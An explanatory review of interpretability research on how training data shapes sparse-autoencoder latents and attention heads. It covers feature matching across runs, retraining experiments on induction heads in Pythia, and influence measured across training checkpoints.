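The text used to train an SAE strongly affects which latents it learns. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, two SAEs for GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed matched on about 55 percent of latents. SAEs trained on different text collections matched on 6 to 29 percent, and the lowest match was between an SAE trained on simple children's stories and one trained on web text.

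Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, show how this can hide an important feature. They studied the refusal direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on chat conversations. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens.

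The chat SAE had a latent that was active at the end of harmful requests, and removing its direction reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The Pile SAE had no such latent. Its closest one seemed to respond to general mentions of harm, and it took more than 32 Pile latents to approximate the refusal direction better than one chat latent did. Anyone with only the Pile SAE could have concluded that the model had no refusal feature. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each corpus, so the random seed could explain some of the difference. However, an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data also captured the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile SAE.

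They suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to learn a latent for them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes another way that an SAE could miss rare features. When a concept varies continuously, such as a position on a circle, an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by using many latents for small arcs of the circle, possibly leaving too few for rarer concepts.

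A latent may also exist but score just too low to be active. Many SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each token and set the others to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, translated maps of how latents affect one another from one SAE run to another. Much of the maps was lost, and the losses were on latents just below the cutoff. The scores before the cutoff would show these latents.

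Researchers who remove documents from the language model's corpus should therefore keep the SAE's corpus the same. If they removed pages about bridges from both, the bridge latent could disappear even though the model still represented bridges. The drawback is that the SAE then learns partly from text unlike anything the new model has seen. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) found that this can reduce stability. For Pythia 2.8B, SAEs with different seeds shared 29 percent of latents when trained on text the model had written, but only 13 percent when trained on a collection of instructions and answers. In tests on five other models, ordinary web text did about as well as the models' own text.

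### Three rules for "the same feature"

The meaning of a causal claim depends on how researchers decide whether the feature is still there.

| Rule | Meaning of "z caused the feature" |
|---|---|
| Match latents by decoder direction | Without z, a new SAE would have no latent close to this direction |
| Refit a probe for a labeled concept | Without z, a linear classifier would be worse at detecting the concept from the model's activations |
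| Score a function, such as copying | Without z, no component would perform the function above a chosen threshold |

**Decoder direction.** This rule comes closest to checking for one particular latent, but it can miss a match or produce a false one. A new SAE might split the old latent into two, neither similar enough to count, or the best available partner might be a different feature. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner, but one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Their average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would have excluded them.

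For models with different starting weights, researchers can instead match latents by their activations on the same text. This can also mislead, since two latents might activate similarly on one corpus and differently on another, much as BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each corpus. Researchers can also train one dictionary on several models at once, as *SharedSAE* (2026) does for four model families. Each latent then has the same index in every model but may not play the same role.

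**Labeled concept.** A probe here is a linear classifier that researchers train to separate inputs with a concept from inputs without it (unrelated to the probe inputs of an influence function). Refitting the probe on the new model, as some data-removal experiments do, can find the concept even if its direction has changed. An SAE can also detect a concept without having the same latent for it. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well the single best latent could detect a given concept, and SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did about as well as the 500-million-token reference, although few of their latents strictly matched those in the reference.

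However, a probe can succeed by detecting information that the model never uses, or a different cue that happens to accompany the concept. Like a good label, it might also work on an untrained network, so researchers should test it on the starting weights.

Researchers can match components across training runs by function. For example, they can score an induction head by how well it copies from earlier text, whatever its number or direction. They need to score every head, because another head may take over the role after retraining, and a researcher who scored only the original would wrongly conclude that the function was gone. Two components could also get the same score through different mechanisms. The main limitation is that few features have a function that researchers understand well enough to measure. The exceptions include several of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found recurring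 across models, which turn off attention heads or change how certain the model is about the next token.

Whichever rule they choose, researchers also need to apply it to repeated runs on unchanged data. Suppose a latent appears in half of the SAEs trained on the original model. Even if removing z had no effect, three new SAEs would all lack the latent one time in eight. If the latent appeared in 95 percent of SAEs, this would happen about one time in 8,000, so its absence from all three would be much stronger evidence that the model had changed.

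Showing that z caused the change requires training several language models with z and several without it, because models also vary from run to run. Most individual neurons would fail this test if the starting weights differed, because they have no close counterpart in other runs even when the data are identical. Asking which documents caused one of these neurons therefore makes sense only for specific starting weights and a specific data order.

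## Removing or repeating the identified examples and retraining

Researchers can test whether some training examples caused a feature by retraining the model without them, or with extra copies of them, and checking for the feature. They have done this for two visual concepts and two kinds of attention head. Removing the top-ranked examples delayed or temporarily weakened the heads, but all of these features still formed.

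### Two concepts in an image classifier

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest test of this kind in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with different random seeds. The training data was about 128,000 images, a tenth of ImageNet, which is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

They studied two concepts, snakes (which make up 17 of the classes) and "high-low frequency" (a place where a finely detailed region meets a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background). For each concept, they trained linear probes on the activations of one layer.

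They then ranked the training images with TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method that averages over several trained models. An image's score estimates how much training on it affected the probe's predictions. The top-ranked images looked sensible. For snakes, they showed whole snakes for a probe on a deep layer and snake-like textures for a probe on an early layer. For the high-low concept, they included pomegranate seeds on a flat background.

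Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 top-ranked images, retrained the networks from scratch, and trained new probes on the layer where both concepts had been clearest. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept, even with 10,000 images removed, about 8 percent of the training set. Accuracy also held up when the probes could use only a few neurons. Konz and colleagues conclude that a network learns a concept from a broad range of examples rather than from a special few.

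That may well be right, but the test could have missed a real effect in several ways.

Konz and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 2,200 snake pictures in the training set were among the 10,000 removed images. If all of them were removed, the network must have used other pictures to learn whatever the probe detects, which would be striking. If most of them remained, we learn little from the experiment about whether the network needs them. The ranking may also have mixed images that help the network recognize snakes with images that help it rule snakes out, because it averages over predictions for the whole validation set, and most of those pictures contain no snake.

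The new probes also trained on the original concept images, including any that the researchers had removed from the network's training set. Using the same images makes the comparison fair, but it means that the network only had to produce activations from which a probe could learn the concept, which even an untrained network might do to some extent. Snake probes did badly on the earliest layer, which is some indirect evidence that the task was not trivial.

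The result for the high-low concept is weaker still. Its validation set had only 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points. Probes on the same network had the same accuracy no matter how many images were missing, which Konz and colleagues attribute to the small set. They had also defined the concept by the ImageNet images that most strongly activated the "high-low frequency" neurons of another network, InceptionV1. These are probably the clearest cases of the pattern, so a network that had become worse at recognizing ordinary cases might still have recognized them.

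Another worry is that the high-low probes detected only edges, which nearly every photograph has. To check, the researchers trained probes to tell the high-low images from images that strongly activate edge and curve neurons. These probes were right about 75 to 90 percent of the time, so the network represents some difference between the two kinds of image. This check again used only 20 validation images.

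The networks also trained for 176 passes through the data before being measured. If removing the images had only delayed the learning of a concept, this experiment would not have shown the delay.

### Which gorillas shape a direction

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, asked a similar question about a model that recognizes individual gorillas. They fine-tuned DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, on photographs of known animals. The training labels did not include the gorillas' sex, but a linear probe could detect it from the model's activations. Given a male and a female that were not in its training data, the probe scored the male higher up to 91 percent of the time.

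The researchers measured a training image's importance to the probe in two ways. One is its contribution. The probe's score for a new image is a sum over training images, in which image i contributes

λᵢ(xᵢ · x),

where xᵢ and x are the activations for the training image and the new image, and λᵢ is a coefficient that comes from fitting the probe. Blackbacks, which are maturing males that can look like adult females, were about four times as common among the biggest contributors as in the training set.

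Nolting and colleagues also measured the effect of removal. They left out all the images of one gorilla, refitted the probe, and repeated this for each gorilla. The probe's best score was 0.91, and no single removal changed the score by more than 0.016. The biggest contributors tended to have the biggest effects when removed, but removing some of them improved the probe.

Removing an example that contributes to a probe may not change the probe's accuracy. Suppose three females are at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and three males are at 7, 8 and 9. A support vector machine, one of the kinds of probe in the study, puts the boundary at 5, halfway between the closest female and male. Only those two animals, at 3 and 7, contribute to the boundary. If we remove the female at 3 and retrain, the boundary moves to 4.5, but all six animals still fall on the correct side, so the probe is just as accurate.

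The researchers refitted only the probe, so these results concern the data that shaped the probe's direction, not the data that led the network to represent sex. Their other experiments suggest that the network already represented sex before it was fine-tuned on gorillas, because a probe on the original DINOv3 detected sex about as well. Fine-tuning did change the direction, especially in the last layer, where the probe directions before and after had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Finding the data that led the network to represent sex would require retraining DINOv3 without some of its original training images.

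### Attention heads in Pythia

Chen and colleagues retrained the language model itself, using the four smallest Pythia models. They studied induction heads and the previous-token heads that induction heads depend on.

They first found when each head forms. To score an induction head, they gave the model a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they measured how much of the head's attention went to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. They tracked this score through training to find each head's formation window, the steps over which its score climbs from noise to a stable level.

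Next, they scored every training sample in that window, about a million per model, with an influence function restricted to the head's own weights. For induction heads, the measurement function captured how much the head directly promotes the correct next token on random repeated sequences. For previous-token heads, it was the head's average attention to the preceding token.

They then retrained the models from the start or from a saved checkpoint, with the same settings and data order as the original Pythia runs. To delete a sample, they discarded its gradient, so the model processed it without learning from it. To repeat samples, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. The table gives the numbers for induction heads.

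| Model | Formation window (steps) | Samples scored | Top-ranked samples selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 to delete, 100,000 to repeat |

Deleting the selected samples weakened the heads or delayed their formation, while deleting the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Repeating the selected samples made the heads form earlier than repeating random ones did. With both deletion and repetition, the heads eventually reached similar scores. In the two larger models, the score first dropped after the extra copies were added, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of faster formation.

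The score measures only attention, so it could in principle have changed without any change in what the head does. To check, the researchers set a head in the 14M model to zero and measured how much the model's score for the correct copied token fell. The deleted, unchanged and repeated runs ranked in the same order on this measure as on the attention score.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether influence scores find anything beyond obvious repetition. Many of the top-ranked samples were repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, code, and repeated strings such as "Aczg". Other researchers had already linked repeated pairs of tokens to induction heads, so Chen and colleagues built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the selected samples and a similar mix of sources. Adding the top-ranked samples still had a larger effect than adding the control set. The ranking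 also worked less well when the measurement function covered only the head's attention and not what the head writes to the output.

This control applies only to adding data. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) sets out a matching test for deletion, in models that learn from artificially generated tables. The test compares removing the top-ranked tasks of some type with removing random tasks of the same type. For induction heads, that would mean deleting 100,000 top-ranked samples in one run and 100,000 random but equally repetitive samples in another. If both runs delayed the formation of the heads equally, the ranking would have identified the right kind of text but not the most important examples of it.

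### Particular samples or a kind of text

Several of the Pythia results suggest that no particular samples are essential.

Influential samples were spread evenly through the data, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14M run with influential samples from earlier or later in training. The replacements worked about as well as the originals and better than random samples. The heads also continued to develop when they discarded the gradients of a random 95 percent of the samples in that window.

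Deleting or repeating samples that the researchers selected for a single induction head also changed the other induction heads. In the 14M model, head scores changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction, but in the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, as if they had taken over its role.

These results may seem hard to reconcile: removing a selected 10 percent delays a head, while removing a random 95 percent does not prevent it. But a simple model accounts for both. Suppose that the speed at which a head forms depends on the average push it gets from the samples that the model learns from. In the 14M model, the top 10 percent of samples contributed up to half of the total positive influence. If we take that share to be exactly half and set the average push to 1, we get:

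| Change to the data | Average push | Time to form, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top 10 percent | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 1.8 times as long |
| Repeat the top 10 percent once | 1.5 / 1.1 = 1.36 | 0.73 times as long |
| Delete a random 10 or 95 percent | 1, but noisier | About the same |
| Delete everything that gives a push | 0 | Never forms |

Real influence scores don't add up this neatly, and a sample's influence changes during training. Still, this simplified additive model shows why the composition of the data can matter much more than its amount. A random 5 percent of the samples has roughly the same mix as the whole.

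Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment close to the one in the last row of the table. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the Pile and left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. For example, if "Golden Gate" appears twice in a passage, the model gets no training signal for predicting "Gate" the second time. This rule excluded 31.7 percent of tokens from the loss. The researchers didn't need attribution scores to choose the tokens, because they already knew what an induction head does.

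After 5,000 steps, the masked model repeated random sequences with 13.3 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for a normally trained model. A control model that ignored the same number of random tokens reached 93.5 percent. In the normal model, 12 of 128 attention heads had matching scores above 80 percent at some point in training. In the masked model, only one did, and it developed gradually. Many of the masked model's best-matching heads also made the correct token less likely. So the heads depend on the training signal from repetition, but not on any particular repetitive document.

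Even this did not remove matching completely. Şahin and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that their rule doesn't cover near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space. A stricter rule, which also covered similar tokens and left out 52.5 percent of the data, suppressed copying further. The second is that the starting weights seem to matter. When the researchers fed the output of a trained early layer into an otherwise untrained model, some later heads already showed a slight tendency to match, and these heads were among the strongest matchers after normal training. A head may therefore become an induction head partly because of its random starting weights rather than the data.

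They also describe concurrent work in which Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the weight of chosen tokens in a model with 3 million parameters. Induction heads formed earlier, later or not at all, depending on these token weights.

The two retraining studies differ on whether induction heads support in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that deleting influential samples also reduced how much the model's predictions improve with longer context, and repeating them increased it. They take this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they grant that a hidden common cause remains possible. Şahin and colleagues found that the improvement with longer context mostly reflects copying. On 34 tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt, their masked model averaged 22.1 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for the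 normal one. A change to the data that affects both a head and an ability doesn't establish that the head produces the ability.

### Writing new data from the pattern

If a kind of text matters more than particular documents, newly written text of that kind should work too. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential samples from the 14M model and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe their patterns. It produced about 900 templates and wrote programs that generate new text from them. The researchers inserted this text into training while the induction heads were forming.

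| Model | Synthetic samples added | Head score without them | Head score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia-70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The scores come from the end of each training interval, so they probably reflect heads forming faster, not stronger heads in the finished model. In the 14M model, synthetic text worked better than the same amount of top-ranked natural text up to 50,000 samples. At 100,000 samples the natural text did better, perhaps because the synthetic text's 900 templates offer too little variety.

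None of the synthetic text existed when the original models were trained, so it can't have caused their heads to form. But the experiment does support the claim that more text with this structure makes the heads form sooner. For the 160M model, templates from its own influential samples raised the score only to 0.521, less than templates from the much smaller 14M model did. This result illustrates the general point in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

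A higher head score may also matter less than it seems. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed copying exercises, each a random 20-token span repeated once, into the training data of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text had the higher early-layer peaks.

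They then removed the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer and tested the models on simple tasks such as choosing an item from a list. Scores fell by 15 to 23 percent for the naturally trained models and by 5 to 15 percent for the models trained with copying exercises. The exercises seem to have produced heads that the models relied on less, possibly because several heads did the same job. The exercises also replaced some natural text, which could account for part of the difference.

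### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Chen and colleagues make stronger claims than their results support. They write that the deletion runs show that the selected samples are necessary for the heads to develop, and that the repetition runs show that they are sufficient.

The heads still eventually reached similar scores, so deleting the samples delayed their formation but did not prevent it. Chen and colleagues likewise call the eventual formation of the heads a collective property of the training data.

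The deletions were also brief. The longest formation window covers less than 1 percent of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, and text of the same kind is common in the rest of the corpus. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if the model never learned from such text. The experiment by Şahin and colleagues is a useful complement because it suggests that the training signal from repetition as a whole is close to necessary for normal induction heads.

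No run tested whether the samples are sufficient, meaning that training on them alone would produce the heads. The researchers added copies of the samples to a dataset that already produced the heads, so the runs show only that the samples speed up formation. A better test would discard the gradients of everything except the selected 10 percent. It would also need a comparison with a random 10 percent, because the heads continued to develop on a random 5 percent.

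The paper's wording, taken literally, is stronger than "removing them hurts" and "adding them helps". The difference matters for filtering training data, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* names as a motive for this kind of research, because removing the top-ranked 10 percent of samples would probably only delay the formation of an induction head. One could still defend the wording as shorthand, and biologists sometimes use the words this way for experiments that disable or add a gene.

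Read this way, the studies of images and of attention heads agree better than they first appear to.

| Study | What the researchers removed | When they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konz and colleagues | Up to 10,000 top-ranked images | End of training | No change in probe accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | About 10 percent of samples in the window, top-ranked | Throughout the window | Heads weaker or later, then similar |
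| Chen and colleagues | 95 percent of samples in the window, at random | Throughout the window | Heads still developed |
| Şahin and colleagues | Loss on all tokens that copying could predict | Throughout training | One strong matching head instead of 12 |

Both attribution studies found little lasting effect from removing top-ranked examples. Chen and colleagues saw a temporary effect because they measured during formation. The studies may also have differed in how influence was distributed across examples. A few samples accounted for much of the influence on the induction heads, while Konz and colleagues found similar scores for most examples of a concept. If all examples have about the same influence, removing the top-ranked ones barely changes the average influence.

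Redundant examples, like the thousand near-identical pages about a bridge, may still have helped cause the feature, but redundancy makes the causes harder to find. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution methods perform worse when a corpus contains redundant text.

Removing or repeating examples may not have even a temporary effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues, including all three researchers behind the Pythia experiments, fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Then they deleted the top or bottom 2.5 percent, or doubled its weight, and trained again from the same base model. The effects were weak and inconsistent, some went in the wrong direction, and using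 other weights didn't help.

Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The models abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when the new responses gave answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect. The ranking had therefore found examples that could change the behavior when edited, although deleting or repeating them had little effect. This experiment measured a behavior rather than a feature, and the models probably had some ability to abstain before fine-tuning. That may be why the results differed from those of the Pythia runs, where the heads were just forming.

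### No such test for SAE features

The Pythia retraining experiments cover only attention heads, not the two SAE latents that Chen and colleagues also traced. Later experiments have combined SAE latents, attribution and retraining, but none of those described below tests whether removing the attributed data prevents a latent from forming.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, come closest. They used a weighted sum of the activations of 75 SAE latents to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to begin its answer with "I can't". They then estimated how a training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the 75 weights. Half of the examples were refusals of harmful requests, and half were helpful answers to harmless ones.

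Some examples had odd side effects. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog had its most unusual effect on the weight of a latent for violent scenes, which is desirable, but it also affected the weights of latents for demeaning requests about protected groups. Habibi and colleagues flagged examples that mainly affected seemingly unrelated latents, removed them, and fine-tuned again. The model's decisions to refuse or comply were correct on 79.5 percent of 200 test prompts after training on all the examples, 80 percent after an automatic rule removed some, and 84 percent after a human reviewer chose which to remove. The model before fine-tuning scored 85 percent.

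The improvement from human review amounts to nine prompts in a single training run, with no comparison run that removes the same number of random examples. More importantly for the question of origins, the experiment measured refusal rather than the presence or strength of a latent. The SAE was also trained on the model before fine-tuning and kept fixed, so it could not have revealed a new feature. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

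*Concept Influence* also removed the most influential of its latent-based groups of fine-tuning examples and retrained the model, but measured how strongly the retrained model showed a trait such as "evil".

A direct test could start with the LaTeX latent in Pythia-70M. Researchers would train several models without its top-ranked samples, several without the same number of random LaTeX samples, and several on the full data. They would then look for the latent in SAEs from many points in training. LaTeX is common in the Pile, so removing the top-ranked samples would probably do no more than delay the latent's appearance. A latent for something rare, such as a single bridge, would better test whether the examples are necessary, because researchers might be able to find and remove nearly every document that mentions it.

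## Following a feature through training

Influence scores computed on a finished model can miss the documents from which it learned a pattern, because the loss gradients on those documents shrink toward zero as the model learns. To find the data that formed a feature, researchers therefore have to study the model while the feature is forming.

### How an early example's effect fades

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that small gradients can also make influence scores numerically unstable. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) does not use influence functions to study how memorization changes during training, because the scores assume that training has converged.

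Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask instead what would have happened if the model had skipped an example z at one particular step s. They calculate a test loss without z minus the loss with z, but the same approach works for any measurement function m. With the sign reversed to match Δ(z), which is the value of m with z minus its value without z, their formula becomes

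Δₛ(z) ≈ −ηₛ ∇m(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇L(z, θₛ).

Here η is the learning rate at each step, H is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch, and θ_T is the final model. The gradient for z is computed at θₛ, the model when it processed z. Two identical pages can therefore have different scores if one came early in training and the other late, whereas an ordinary influence function always gives them the same score.

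The product in brackets describes how later training changes the effect of skipping z. Suppose we train the three-point model from w = 0 on all three points at once, with a learning rate of 0.05. The first step takes w to 0.55, or only to 0.10 if we skip A. The gap between the two runs is then 0.45, and each later step multiplies it by 1 − 0.05 × 11, which is also 0.45. After ten steps the gap is about 0.0003, so skipping A once makes almost no difference to the final model, although A caused most of the first step's change in w. Similarly, Wang and colleagues explain that an early document about quantum computing loses influence if later documents cover the same subject.

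So besides accounting for when the model saw each example, we need to measure the feature soon after it forms, before later data can make up for a missing example.

Wang and colleagues tested their estimates by retraining a small network on MNIST without individual images. The estimates correlated strongly with the real effects, while ordinary influence scores correlated very weakly. They then trained Pythia-410M on 1 percent of the Pile. Data from a very brief period at the start strongly influenced the final model, data from a long stretch after that had little influence, and influence rose gradually toward the end. A feature that formed during the long stretch would be especially hard to trace from the finished model. The method must store information about every example's gradient, which took 171 GB even for this small run. It also treats training as plain gradient descent, although language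 models are usually trained with Adam, a more complicated optimizer.

### Influence that peaks or changes sign

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict that an example's influence can peak, or switch between helpful and harmful, when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. The prediction comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings work equally well.

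The theory replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameter settings, called the posterior, which favors settings that fit the data. With n training examples, the posterior favors regions of parameter space where

nL + λ log n

is low. L is the average loss, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. A low λ means that many nearby settings work about as well. Suppose a simple region has L = 1.01 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 1.00 and λ = 20. The posterior favors the simple region up to about 9,100 examples and the complex one after that. Such a switch is a phase transition.

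To measure influence, Lee and colleagues sample many parameter settings near a checkpoint and record the loss on z and the value of m for each. The influence of z is

−Cov(L(z), m).

A Bayesian influence function predicts that giving z more weight will raise m if m tends to be high where the loss on z is low. It doesn't need an inverse Hessian or a converged model. Lee and colleagues use the loss on another example as m, so a negative score means that z helps reduce that loss.

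During a transition, the covariance gains an extra term equal to p(1 − p) times the product of the changes in loss on the two examples, where p is the probability of the new region. If the transition lowers the loss on both "dog" and "cat" by 1, the term is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but less than 0.05 when p = 0.05, so influence can peak midway through the transition. If the transition instead raised the loss on "cat" by 1, the term would be −0.25 at p = 0.5, which could reverse the sign of the total influence.

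Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the properties of eight living things. The network first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" at first helps it learn about sparrows, because both are animals, but becomes harmful when the network starts to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network's representations of the items split apart.

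A mathematical derivation and retraining without "dog" gave similar curves, although the team had picked the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining. In another test, they removed "dog" for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at various points in training. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning "cat" the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. They measured the loss only during those 100 epochs, so the test doesn't show whether the effects lasted.

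In Pythia-14M, the measured influence between tokens with similar roles in the text changed during training. Influence between tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to strengthen at step 128, peaked around step 30,000, and then declined. Training on opening brackets initially helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but later made those predictions worse.

Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show in detail how induction heads form, so the team trained their own 14M model and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences whose second half repeats the first. No two sequences shared any tokens. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply just after the induction heads' scores began to rise, but influence between the first halves did not.

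Finally, they trained a model with 3 million parameters and multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four for 500 steps at a time.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | Form around step 7,000 |
| 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 | Form late, or no stable heads |
| 2,000–2,500 | Similar timing, but scores stay high for longer |
| 3,000–3,500, 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | Form earlier, in some cases by step 5,000 |

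All the models had the same starting weights and data order, so the differences come from the timing of the extra weight. But each window had only one model, so the pattern could differ with other starting weights.

The same kind of data can therefore speed up or delay a feature, depending on when the model trains on it. Lee and colleagues point out that adding up scores from all of training could hide this, because helpful and harmful effects could cancel. The total might correctly describe the finished model but not show an example's role in forming a feature.

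These experiments measured influence on losses, not on a feature's activation. Using the activation as m would give the feature's influence curve, but that requires recognizing the feature at each checkpoint.

### Dating a feature

Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint would bring back the matching problem, since even two SAEs for the same model can learn different latents. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoid this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that they train on many checkpoints at once. Write hₜ(x) for the activations of checkpoint t on token x. The crosscoder computes

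f(x) = σ(Σₜ W_encᵗ hₜ(x) + b_enc)

and reconstructs each checkpoint's activations as

ĥₜ(x) = W_decᵗ f(x) + b_decᵗ.

All the checkpoints share the list of latent activations, f(x), so a latent keeps the same index throughout training. Each checkpoint has its own decoder direction for the latent, and the length of that direction measures the feature's strength there. Training penalizes this length, pushing it toward zero at checkpoints where the latent doesn't help.

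To check this measure, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The probes' errors fell as the decoder vector got longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

They applied the method to 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, with a modest correlation (0.31 for 100 features).

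The general pattern held for two other random seeds, a GPT-2 model, different text for the crosscoder, and half as many checkpoints. However, *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), another study of Pythia, leaves open whether the three-phase timing it found would be similar for other architectures or training data.

Most features changed direction around step 1,000, and their new directions were nearly perpendicular to their old ones. A researcher who used a feature's final direction to measure it at step 500 would probably be measuring something else.

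There are several reasons to be careful with these dates:

- **Information from later checkpoints.** The crosscoder computes f(x) from all the checkpoints together. Suppose a latent is active on "Gate" in "Golden Gate" but not in "garden gate". A random network already has a consistent vector for the token "Gate", so the latent could have a nonzero decoder length at step 0, before the network can tell the two uses apart. The probes could make the same mistake.
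- **Scale.** *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which uses a similar crosscoder, notes that multiplying all of a latent's decoder lengths by the same number need not change the fit. One can therefore compare a feature's strength at two checkpoints, but not the strengths of two features.
- **Splitting over time.** Ge and colleagues found three latents for long repeated passages, each active during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries had more such latents. A new latent may therefore reflect a small change in an old feature.
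- **Changing meaning.** *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that some features in Pythia went from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical categories, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. The data that formed the early version may differ from the data that made it more general.

The estimated date of formation also depends on what researchers measure. Chen and colleagues used attention scores to place the formation of an induction head in Pythia-14M between steps 1,000 and 1,999, but the influence between repeated tokens had begun to strengthen at step 128.

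A reliable date for when a feature formed rules out some causes. Data the model first processed after the feature formed can't have caused it, and no training data produced a feature that was already present at step 0. For a feature that forms by step 1,000, this excludes more than 99 percent of Pythia's training steps.

But this still leaves about a million samples, because Pythia processes 1,024 at each step. Dates are much less precise late in training, where Ge and colleagues' checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, or about 14 million samples.

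The data from just before a feature appears also need not be special. A pot of water might boil after ten minutes on a stove, even though the heat was the same throughout. In Pythia, the samples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly through training. Ge and colleagues also found that models first learn how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and that most features begin to form only after that. When a feature appears could therefore depend on what the model has already learned, even if the data hasn't changed.

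### Choosing data to change a model's internals

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a desired internal structure and calculate how to change the training data to produce it. They use susceptibilities, which measure how a model's internals would respond to a small shift in the data.

Let μ be a list of measurements of the model's internals, averaged over the posterior near the trained model, and let h be a list of weights on different kinds of data. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility of measurement i to data of kind k is

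χᵢₖ = ∂μᵢ/∂hₖ.

For an attention head, the measurement is how much the loss rises when the head's weights vary and all other weights stay fixed. This measures how tightly the loss constrains the head, not what the head does. Wang and Murfet estimate the head's susceptibility to a token as

−Cov(measurement, loss on the token − average loss),

which is nearly the same formula as the Bayesian influence function. One could use a latent's activation as the measurement instead.

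For small changes, dμ = χ dh. To find the data change that would produce a desired dμ, they calculate

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

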